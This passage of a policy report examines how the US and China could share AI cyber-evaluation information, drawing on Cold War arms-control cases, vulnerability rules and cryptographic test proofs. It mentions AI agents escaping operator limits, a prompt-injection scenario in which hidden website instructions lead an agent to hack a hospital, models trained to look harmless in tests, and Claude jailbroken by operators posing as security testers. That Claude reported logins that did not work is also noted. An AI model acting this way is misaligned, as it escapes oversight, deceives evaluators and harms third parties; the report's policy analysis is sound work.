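That danger can be hard to see from outside. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed United Nations inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. If the United States or China refused to open an AI laboratory, the reason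 would be just as unclear. The case also weakens the usual proposal for a neutral inspector, who would help only if both sides believed that the other's spies could not obtain the findings.

Better inspection methods can help rivals accept more openness. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later settled on narrower access for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The American side devised a sensor for one missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. An equivalent for AI would show whether a model exceeded an agreed level of cyberattack ability and reveal nothing else about it.

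### Two scales for dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate 24 weapons technologies on two scales to find out which ones make the condition hard to meet. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it affects how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it affects how much an inspection would give away.

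| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970, with few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft, with deals that restrict or avoid inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology, with intrusive inspections that states accept | Cyber weapons, drones and space technology since 1970, with almost no deals |

Nuclear technology shows why both scales matter. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors need close access. States have accepted this access because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their armed forces.

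Vaynman and Volpe use four criteria to judge how easily a technology's military uses can be distinguished from its civilian ones: its physical properties, how developers make it, how states deploy it and how fast they can convert it. AI cyber capability is hard to distinguish on all four. A model is a file with no visible military features, and much the same training makes it good at finding flaws for either use. A military unit may deploy it differently from a bank's security team, but outsiders cannot see the networks they use. Converting it may take only a new instruction.

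Integration is high because the technology is easy to copy and has many uses. The same model that looks for flaws may also write a company's software or help an army plan its supplies. Cyber weapons are already in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where both problems are severe, and they expect AI to end up there too. The one agreement they found in that zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major problems with verification.

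Anti-satellite weapons are a useful precedent. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, while the United States worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites. In 1984, the Reagan administration argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections might reveal too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed, although the two countries reached agreements on missiles in the same period.

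AI need not go the same way, because technologies can move between categories. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) of the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like civilian space rockets. If better satellites made the difference, better tools for testing AI from outside might help too. If the missiles' appearance made the difference, governments would need military AI to become visibly different from civilian AI, which seems unlikely for AI used in hacking.

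Political conditions also matter. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* notes that verification becomes relevant only once both sides are open to a deal. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour instead of capability. The United States and China could promise not to attack hospitals, for instance, without inspecting each other's models. But a government can respond only after the damage is done, and with hacking it must also establish who did it.

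### Two Cold War cases in which sharing worked

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyon‌e from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Both countries would be safer if neither had an accidental or unauthorised explosion. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were also simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. The devices did not make bombs more powerful, and the United States lost nothing if the Soviets ignored the designs, so it did not need inspections.

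The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 required much more access. American and Soviet scientists each measured an underground nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to find out whether their instruments could check compliance with a 1974 treaty that limited such tests to 150 kilotons. The scientists could measure the size of the explosion from outside the bomb, so they did not need to see its design. The two sides also gave each other comparable access. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

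AI cyber capability meets one of these conditions. Both countries have an interest in avoiding accidents, because each is safer if the other's agents stay under control. But the locks were easy to share because they improved safety without adding power, and the two are mostly not so separate in AI cyber capability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on human feedback, which can make it both safer and more capable. Similarly, explaining how to stop a cyberattack may also reveal how to carry it out.

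There is no agreed limit on AI hacking ability comparable to the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, and no measure of it as steady as the size of an explosion. A model's score on a hacking test can change with the software it is given and the time it is allowed, and a new version of the model can make the result obsolete within months. Records of these tests can also reveal attack methods, whereas the size of an explosion does not reveal how to build a bomb.

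A simple method for keeping agents inside a test environment might be similar to a permissive action link, if it did not help anyone attack. But both Cold War cases are famous because they worked, so they are poor evidence of how often such sharing succeeds.

### Do warnings and shared tests need less openness?

Much of this theory concerns limits on arms, but rivals can cooperate on AI risk without such limits. If Beijing tells Washington that an AI agent has escaped, or the two agree on how to run a safety test, neither gives up a weapon or needs inspectors to check that the other has complied. In the invented example, such an arrangement might need transparency of only 0.1, below the 0.2 that both sides can tolerate. Jervis's argument about how much a state loses when it is cheated also applies, because a government that sends a careful warning and never gets one in return has lost little.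 Bucknall and colleagues find that shared protocols and research into verification may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals.

This objection is convincing for a single warning but weaker for a promise to report every serious incident, because silence could mean either that nothing happened or that the other government is hiding an incident. Checking would require access that both governments would probably refuse. Even a single warning needs some supporting evidence, since a false one could send defenders to the wrong place. Supplying that evidence reveals some information, though far less than an inspection would.

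Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two small groups to rate 12 possible topics for official US-China talks on AI safety. One group was seven people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues, and the other was six people who worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial (Track II) dialogues. The former officials gave a better-than-even rating for feasibility to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to close vulnerabilities in open-source software. The second rating suggests that even sceptical negotiators see room for some defensive work on hacking, although Kimmel says it would require close cooperation. The sample was tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, and the former officials were all American.

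Cooperation can also collapse when the subject requires each side to reveal little. Ten years ago, China and the United States jointly opened a centre near Beijing for nuclear security, which includes keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, though experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Governments may need a tolerable level of exposure to cooperate, but they also need a reason to keep talking.

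### Why leaders and followers see openness differently

The leading country worries that openness will help its rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues note that joint safety research could do this through its results or through the knowledge and resources that partners share. The United States has the stronger closed models, and even demonstrating how it tests them might reveal something useful to China. Secrecy matters less if Chinese developers are likely to discover the same thing a few months later anyway, but a few months can matter a good deal in hacking.

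The country that is behind has different worries. Inspections may reveal its weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. A limit may also lock in its inferior position. Kimmel argues that China seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating "from 'behind'", and sees a strong parallel in its approach to AI. Vaynman and Volpe also describe China as unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up.

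The follower has some reason to question the leader's motives. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), distinguishes three aims of arms control negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. Governments often pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Beijing can therefore suspect that an American safety proposal is partly an attempt to stay ahead, even if the safety concern is sincere. Kimmel cites an article in which Chinese state media accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. American critics, in turn, suspect that China would give up very little and use long negotiations to delay change.

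The two countries also differ in how much outsiders can already learn about them. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their country's openness put it at a disadvantage to the more secretive Soviet Union. They therefore had more to gain from inspections, which the Soviets resisted. The same reasoning could apply to American and Chinese government work on AI, though China's open-weight models make some of its commercial progress unusually easy to examine.

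A follower can still welcome openness when it expects to learn. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China was a latecomer to nuclear science, power and safety when cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s. China was eager to learn, and the United States was eager to resume work with Chinese scientists even though it was far ahead. An American proposal to inspect AI laboratories would offer China much less. Permissive action links avoided this problem because the United States gave the Soviet Union something useful without asking to see Soviet weapons in return.

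## What could each government disclose without arming the other?

The United States could share its technology for locking nuclear weapons because it would not help an attacker. Little of what either government knows about AI and hacking is quite as safe to share, but some kinds of information would help an attacker far more than others. The kinds of information also differ in how much keeping them secret harms safety.

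### Seven kinds of information

| What one government discloses | What the other learns | What an attacker could do with it | What safety loses if it stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Where a product is weak before a repair exists | Break in at once | Little, provided the product's maker hears of the flaw |
| Evaluation scores | How capable a model was on a given date | Little directly, though a high score marks a model worth stealing | Each side may assume the worst about the other's models |
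| Evaluation tasks and methods | Which skills the tester looks for and how to get a model's best performance | Improve its own hacking model, or train a model to look harmless in the test | Nobody can compare the two countries' results |
| Safeguards | How a developer blocks misuse and contains agents | Search for ways around the exact filters | Developers repeat each other's mistakes |
| Security of model weights | How a developer protects its most valuable files | Plan a theft | A badly guarded model may reach criminals |
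| Incident reports | What failed, and sometimes which weakness an agent used | Repeat the attack until someone closes the weakness | An accident may look like an attack |
| Terminology and testing standards | What the other side means by its words | Almost nothing | Each side may misread the other's warnings |

Governments can keep unpatched vulnerabilities from each other with little loss of safety. The company that makes the product has to write the patch, and a government that finds a flaw can tell that company without telling a rival government. Users are left at risk when the government tells nobody so that it can use the flaw itself.

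Whether to disclose scores is harder to decide. A score doesn't show anyone how to carry out an attack, and AISI and CAISI published Kimi K3's results in July 2026. But the American government keeps its newest hacking benchmark secret, including the threshold at which a model needs special handling. Asia Society attributes this to a concern that publishing the threshold could reveal sensitive information about attack and defence. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the secrecy but accepts that it stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Both reasons apply mainly to the threshold and the tasks. A score alone reveals less, though a rival can still learn from it how far behind it is.

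Keeping scores secret is also risky. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as warning that without some visibility leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst". An exchange might be uneven at first, since only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to the research group Concordia AI (cited in Thorbecke, 2026).

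Test tasks and methods are more useful to an attacker than test scores. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testers use techniques to get a model's best performance, which a rival could apply directly to its own models. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which sharply improved performance on many tasks. Some developers now build it into their models. A good hacking test also lets anyone training a hacking model measure its progress.

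A developer can often explain the general design of a safeguard while keeping the details secret. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risk in a Top Secret setting. According to Asia Society, the agency also worked with Anthropic on filters that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are receiving the method through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. This approach is harder to apply to hacking, because a request to attack a network may be legitimate if the network's owner has agreed to it.

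The same division between principle and detail applies to model weights. Bucknall and colleagues think that each developer must keep its own security measures confidential, but that countries could still develop common standards for protecting weights. Countries already agree on cryptography standards through international bodies while keeping their own systems secure.

Incident reports are useful even without technical detail. Thorbecke reports that the head of Hugging Face has wondered what would have happened if the company had not disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. In a first report, a government could disclose that an agent had escaped and which networks it might reach, but withhold the weakness it exploited until someone had fixed it. That would still help the recipient tell an accident from an attack.

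Differences in terminology can cause confusion. In October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. By then the administration had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, and CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* gives the central definition, under which a "control incident" occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set.

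National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action is not "uninstructed" if an outsider caused it by planting hidden instructions in something the agent read. Suppose a Chinese company's agent reads such instructions on a website and breaks into an American hospital's network. If China used a broader definition, it would report the case as a loss of control, and it might wonder why the United States never reported anything similar. The two governments could clear this up by exchanging definitions, which would not help an attacker.

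### Four risks and four areas of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* is the most systematic attempt to distinguish safe cooperation from unsafe cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues begin with four risks a country takes when it works with a rival on AI safety.

- **Advancing AI everywhere.** Safety research can also make models more capable, including at dangerous things.
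- **Helping the rival catch up.** The rival may gain more from the work than its partner does.
- **Exposing other secrets.** To estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in depth.
- **Giving the rival a chance to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor, meaning a secret way in, in software that both sides use.

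They then judge how far each risk applies to four areas of research.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
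| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms are technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The ratings are low mainly because verification checks something the model's owner has already stated, whereas an evaluation usually sets out to discover something new about the model. The two sides can decide in advance which facts to check, and a method for confirming the amount of computing power probably won't improve anyone's model.

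Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft first, and both sides knew roughly what the cameras would capture.

Verification research still carries some risk. A method built into chips may require detailed knowledge of those chips, and inspectors counting equipment in a data centre may notice how its owner protects it. A partner could also build a backdoor into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

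Protocols are written procedures and standards. They include criteria for companies' safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, standards for protecting weights, and joint reviews of existing research, such as the International AI Safety Report. Writing them mostly means agreeing on what everyone already knows, and it doesn't require access to a rival's model. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have used international standards bodies to promote their own interests, though Bucknall and colleagues regard Chinese misuse of the process as the exception.

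Infrastructure means shared equipment and software for safety research. A country could divert a shared computing cluster to training its own models, or tamper with the software. Some testing software, such as AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, carries much less risk.

Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations more sensitive because they involve techniques for getting the best out of a model and, in fields such as hacking, specialist knowledge. Joint testing may also require access to the rival's model. The researchers see much less difficulty with tests for false or biased content. They consider cooperation on evaluations or infrastructure harder but do not advise against it.

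These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of leaks from actual joint projects. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, so a panel from both countries might rate some risks differently. The paper dates from April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview, and its ratings cover AI safety in general. Evaluations of hacking are probably more sensitive than the "moderate" rating suggests.

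The paper deliberately sets aside the benefits of cooperating in each area, so a low rating also doesn't mean that cooperation would achieve much. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new. Sharing them can prevent misunderstandings between the two governments, but neither would learn what the other's models can do.

### What American rules allow

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose previously unknown security flaws that its agencies find or acquire. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of getting a flaw fixed against its value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. The NSA runs the secretariat. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, normally to the product's maker, but allows the government to keep a flaw for its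 own use. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) describes such flaws, known as zero-days, as a strategic resource in US-China competition, which helps explain why Washington keeps that option.

Export rules limit what private companies and researchers can send abroad. Since March 2022, the Commerce Department has controlled exports of certain tools for creating, delivering or directing intrusion software, along with related technical knowledge. A licence exception covers many ordinary security exports, but it is much narrower for China and generally unavailable for sales to the Chinese government. The controls on technical knowledge exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents, so an American researcher can still warn a Chinese manufacturer about a flaw. The rules also exclude published material, so they do little to restrict a tool like Artex that its developer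 posts on GitHub.

The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with AI models directly. As part of the classified hacking test, agencies must set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, so officials could see it well before the public does. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

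The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate how they search for vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The Treasury has to consult the NSA, which also attacks foreign networks. The order contains no rule on whether the NSA may use flaws it learns about this way. A Chinese official could reasonably have the same suspicion about the clearinghouse that Americans have about China's reporting system.

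Even American developers may get limited insight into how officials evaluate their models, according to the US law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The government shares assessments with them only "as appropriate". *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government finished the voluntary framework on 3 August without publishing it. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In late August, the NSA's deputy director also declined to identify the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

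Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy by arguing that early access gives the United States a head start in learning what new models can do, including in attacks. That is a sensible reason to keep the results private, but it also gives Beijing reason to doubt that an American offer to compare tests is only about safety.

CAISI used to offer a more open alternative, but it has not resumed publishing evaluations. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) describes a centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre still helps to write guidance, such as the October incident practices, so the United States currently publishes more about procedures than about results. Bucknall and colleagues recommend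 a similar division between rivals, although this one came about for domestic reasons.

### What Chinese rules allow

China's main rules on vulnerabilities require companies to give information to the government. MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules in July 2021, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force since that September. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* cites Article 7.2, which requires companies to report a flaw to MIIT's information-sharing platform within two days of discovering it.

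Some English-language accounts make the rules sound broader than they are. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, Mok's (2021) summary for lawyers, places the duty on companies that provide network products. Vumetric's short news item, *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), extends it to anyone in China who finds a flaw. *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评*, by 段 and 解 (2021), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, specifies that the rules ban illegally collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* describes the ban without limiting it to illegal activity.

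According to Vumetric, the rules also bar anyone from sharing details of an undisclosed flaw with organisations or individuals abroad, except the product's manufacturer. A researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in an American program could therefore tell the company that makes it, but not CISA. The restriction seems aimed at private parties, so it might not stop the Chinese government from sending a warning itself.

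The rules' stated purpose is defensive. According to Mok's summary, companies are to patch flaws promptly and help customers protect themselves. American critics accept that patching happens but believe that the vulnerability reports also supply China's hackers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, claims in *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities that companies and researchers submit to the government. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) studied the system in *Sleight of hand*, for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, they concluded that the government shares the reports with state-sponsored hackers.

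Other evidence is less direct. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the American security company Recorded Future, argues that the rules give the state first access to zero-days and, together with hacking contests and private contractors, "likely" sustain one of the world's largest stocks of them. Insurance Journal (2025) describes files apparently leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese security firm. In one chat, employees discuss a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. However, contest entries are a separate source from the two-day reports.

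The two-day rule ensures that a government body hears about many flaws before a patch is ready. The public evidence is much less clear on how often these reports reach hackers and how many of them are worth using. Most of the accusers are American institutions or companies, though the leaked files, if genuine, are Chinese.

The Chinese rules also weaken the simplest way to keep a flaw from a rival government, which is to tell only the maker. If an American researcher reports a flaw to a Chinese company, the company must tell MIIT within two days. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 computers, the patch came out on day 10. Hackers who heard through the ministry on day 2 would have about 30,500 computer-days by day 40, compared with 19,600 if they had to wait for the patch. An American agency that found the same flaw and kept it secret could get even more computer-days, since the maker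 might never write a patch.

### Checking a claim while revealing less

A government may want to check a rival's claim without learning everything behind it, and the rival will usually insist on that limit. Several methods could help, but some are much more developed than others.

| Method | What it can keep hidden | How far it has come | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging methods but not results | Models and scores | Allied institutes have used shared testing software | Neither side learns what the other found |
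| Testing by a third party | The model from the rival government | In use within countries and between allies | Both sides must trust the tester |
| Sealed test sets | The tasks | In use at American government bodies | Whoever runs the model can see the tasks |
| Secure computing environments | The tasks and the model from each other's owners | Early proofs of concept | Both sides must trust the hardware |
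| Cryptographic proofs | The tasks, the model and the score | Research | Proofs are costly to produce for large models |
| Monitoring computing power | What the models do | Mostly proposed | Says little about hacking ability |

Governments already share testing methods without handing over models. Bucknall and colleagues note that an international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot test using both Inspect and Moonshot, software tools each developed by a single country. The United States and China could use the same software separately and keep their results private. Each would then understand how the other tests, which would make any scores shared later easier to interpret.

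Sealed test sets prevent developers from training their models on the test data, as they can with published sets. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that grades models on data it does not release (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls this data "sequestered data".

CAISI has also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports results for about 30 models. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. A Scale executive says the company kept the questions away from models so that the results would be trustworthy. DualChem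 shows that a tester can publish findings while withholding the questions. But it covers only chemistry, and it involves an American company and an American agency, which have far less to hide from each other than Washington and Beijing do.

A sealed test between rivals can't easily protect both the tasks and the model. To test a closed Chinese model, CAISI would have to either send its tasks to a server in China, where the owner could read them, or get the model from its developer, in which case CAISI could copy it. A neutral tester could hold both, but it would face the same suspicion of spying as the inspectors in Iraq.

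A secure computing environment is meant to replace the neutral tester with a machine. Part of a processor keeps the data inside it encrypted, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The processor also signs a statement of which program it ran. The Chinese developer could load its model and CAISI could load its tasks without either seeing what the other had loaded. Bucknall and colleagues mention early proofs of concept that kept test data private. A long hacking test, in which an agent acts across a whole simulated network, would be a much larger job than a set of questions.

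A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware to show that a statement is true without revealing why. In principle, a developer could prove that a particular model gave certain answers to hidden questions and that those answers earned a given score. Bucknall and colleagues list such verifiable audits as a possible area for cooperation, along with methods for checking whether a developer trained a model on a given set of data. But proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it, and a frontier model's calculations are enormous.

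Some researchers hope to go further and prove that an AI system will always behave as specified. Engineers have used such formal proofs on ordinary software for decades. But Bucknall and colleagues consider the methods severely underdeveloped for language models and complex agents, so formal proofs are a poor basis for an agreement in the next few years.

Monitoring computing power would let inspectors check how many advanced chips a country has and roughly how it uses them. Bucknall and colleagues describe the hardware methods as early-stage. The monitoring devices would have to resist tampering, and inspectors might still need spot checks, for example of chip shipments. This approach is better suited to limiting the training of very large models than to limiting hacking, because adapting an existing model for attack takes little computing power.

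### Proving that a test took place

Suppose China wants to show the United States that a developer tested a new model for hacking ability, without revealing the tasks or the score. The following procedure is hypothetical and combines methods at different stages of development.

First, the two governments agree on a shared test protocol and publish it, which reveals almost nothing. The protocol sets 70 tasks, the same number as in AISI's set of separate problems, with five attempts at each task and a time limit for each attempt.

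Next, the Chinese tester publishes a digital fingerprint of the model and of each task. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. Before calculating the fingerprints, the tester adds random characters to each task so that the Americans cannot guess a task and check whether its fingerprint matches. Once the fingerprints are public, China cannot swap the model or the tasks without the Americans noticing.

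The test then runs inside a secure computing environment. At the end, the processor signs a statement that the model and tasks match their published fingerprints and that the model made 350 attempts at the tasks. It also fingerprints the score, so that China could reveal the score later and prove that it is unchanged. The United States learns that the test took place and when, but does not see the tasks, answers or score.

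China could still cheat by filling the test with trivial tasks. To discourage this, the Americans could choose a few tasks at random for the tester to reveal after the test. If 35 of the 70 tasks are trivial, revealing three has an 88% chance of exposing at least one. If only seven are trivial, the chance is 27%, and revealing ten tasks would raise it to 68%. The Americans learn something from every task they see, and those tasks can't be used in future tests. The tester can limit the damage by planting invented flaws in invented software, as AISI does on its cyber ranges, so that no revealed task exposes a flaw in a real product.

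Fingerprints also don't show that China tested the right model. If the developer publishes the weights, the Americans can download them and check that the fingerprint matches. With a closed model, the developer could test one version and sell another, unless the secure hardware also checked the model that customers use. And the procedure wouldn't reveal a stronger model that the government kept secret.

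The test may be weak even if everyone follows the rules, for instance if the tester makes little effort to draw out the model's abilities. A strict protocol could specify how to draw them out, but neither government wants to share the best techniques.

The proof would be more informative if it also showed something about the result, such as that the model scored below an agreed danger threshold. A zero-knowledge proof could show this without revealing the exact score. The two governments would first have to agree on the threshold, and the United States keeps its own secret, but they could set a separate one based on public tests. A refusal to provide the proof would then also be informative, since the obvious explanation would be that the model had scored above the threshold.

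Both governments would also have to trust the processor. American companies design most of the advanced chips that such a test would use, and Beijing might suspect that they contain a hidden way to read the Chinese model. A Chinese chip could raise similar suspicions in Washington. Running the test on one chip from each country and requiring the results to match would protect the result, but either chip could still leak the model or the tasks. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a rival's chip, because the Chinese tester could produce it on its own machines and the Americans could check it on theirs.

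## How have hacking and accusations of hacking affected trust?

Cryptography may one day let a government check a rival's claim about an AI model without trusting the rival, but there is no comparable way to check a promise not to hack. The United States and China made such a promise in 2015, and each now accuses the other of breaking into systems that its own economy depends on.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

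In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, and set up a twice-yearly ministerial dialogue with a hotline for urgent problems.

The agreement did not cover spying for political or military purposes, so it left out the theft of records on about 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office, which American officials blamed on China. Washington accepts that governments spy on each other but treats stealing on behalf of companies as a separate offence. Beijing first accepted that distinction under pressure, after the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014 and openly considered sanctions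 before the summit.

In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese government. It found far fewer intrusions by mid-2016, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Another company, CrowdStrike, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government tried to break into one of its customers the day after the agreement was announced.

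The agreement therefore cannot explain the whole decline. FireEye also attributed it to the American charges, public exposure of Chinese hacking and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which tightened central control over military hackers. Other analysts suspected that the hacking was moving from the military to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), whose hackers were harder to catch.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the agreement, though he added that attacks had dropped markedly after it. A month later, the US Justice Department charged two men with stealing from dozens of companies in association with the MSS, and accused China of breaking its promise. China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated. By then the ministerial dialogue had lapsed and the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing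 had less to gain from restraint.

The promise was hard to verify, partly because it concerned the purpose of a theft. An investigator may be able to show that someone copied the design of a jet engine, but it is much harder to show whether the design went to the air force, which the agreement allowed, or to a state-owned company that makes civilian engines, which it prohibited.

The two governments also had no inspectors, so they relied on victims and security companies to notice intrusions. Suppose hackers break into 50 companies a month and investigators notice 60% of the cases, or 30. If the hackers become more careful and investigators notice only 20%, the count falls by two-thirds, to ten, even though the hackers are stealing as much as before. FireEye's evidence suggests that some of the decline was real, but nobody outside the Chinese government could say how much.

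### American and allied accusations

American officials now worry about sabotage as well as theft. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access for at least five years in some cases. The choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war. Infosecurity Magazine reports that many outside experts also believe China is preparing for such disruption.

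China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center called Volt Typhoon an American invention and linked the activity to a criminal ransomware group. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had made indirect remarks that came close to admitting the hacking and connected it with American support for Taiwan. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing has not confirmed the account.

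Salt Typhoon, a separate group, looks more like traditional espionage. American officials said in 2024 that it had broken into at least nine US telecommunications companies, where it collected call records and listened to some calls. It also reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. By August 2025, the FBI had counted victims in 80 countries. China denies involvement.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) brought AI into these accusations. The company said that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic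 estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making decisions at four to six points per campaign. People also had to check Claude's results, because it reported obtaining logins that did not work and presented public information as secret.

Outside researchers questioned how new the attack was and complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. Anthropic did not publish technical traces, such as server addresses, that other companies could have compared with their own records. It also did not explain what connected the group to the Chinese state. Some critics pointed out that the attackers used ordinary, freely available tools and mostly failed, while others suspected Anthropic of advertising how powerful its product was. Anthropic first claimed that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but had to correct this to thousands in total, often several per second.

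Later cases, such as the July 2026 intrusion in Taiwan, make Anthropic's account of what the AI did easier to believe, but they provide no further evidence for the company's claim about who directed the AI.

### Chinese accusations

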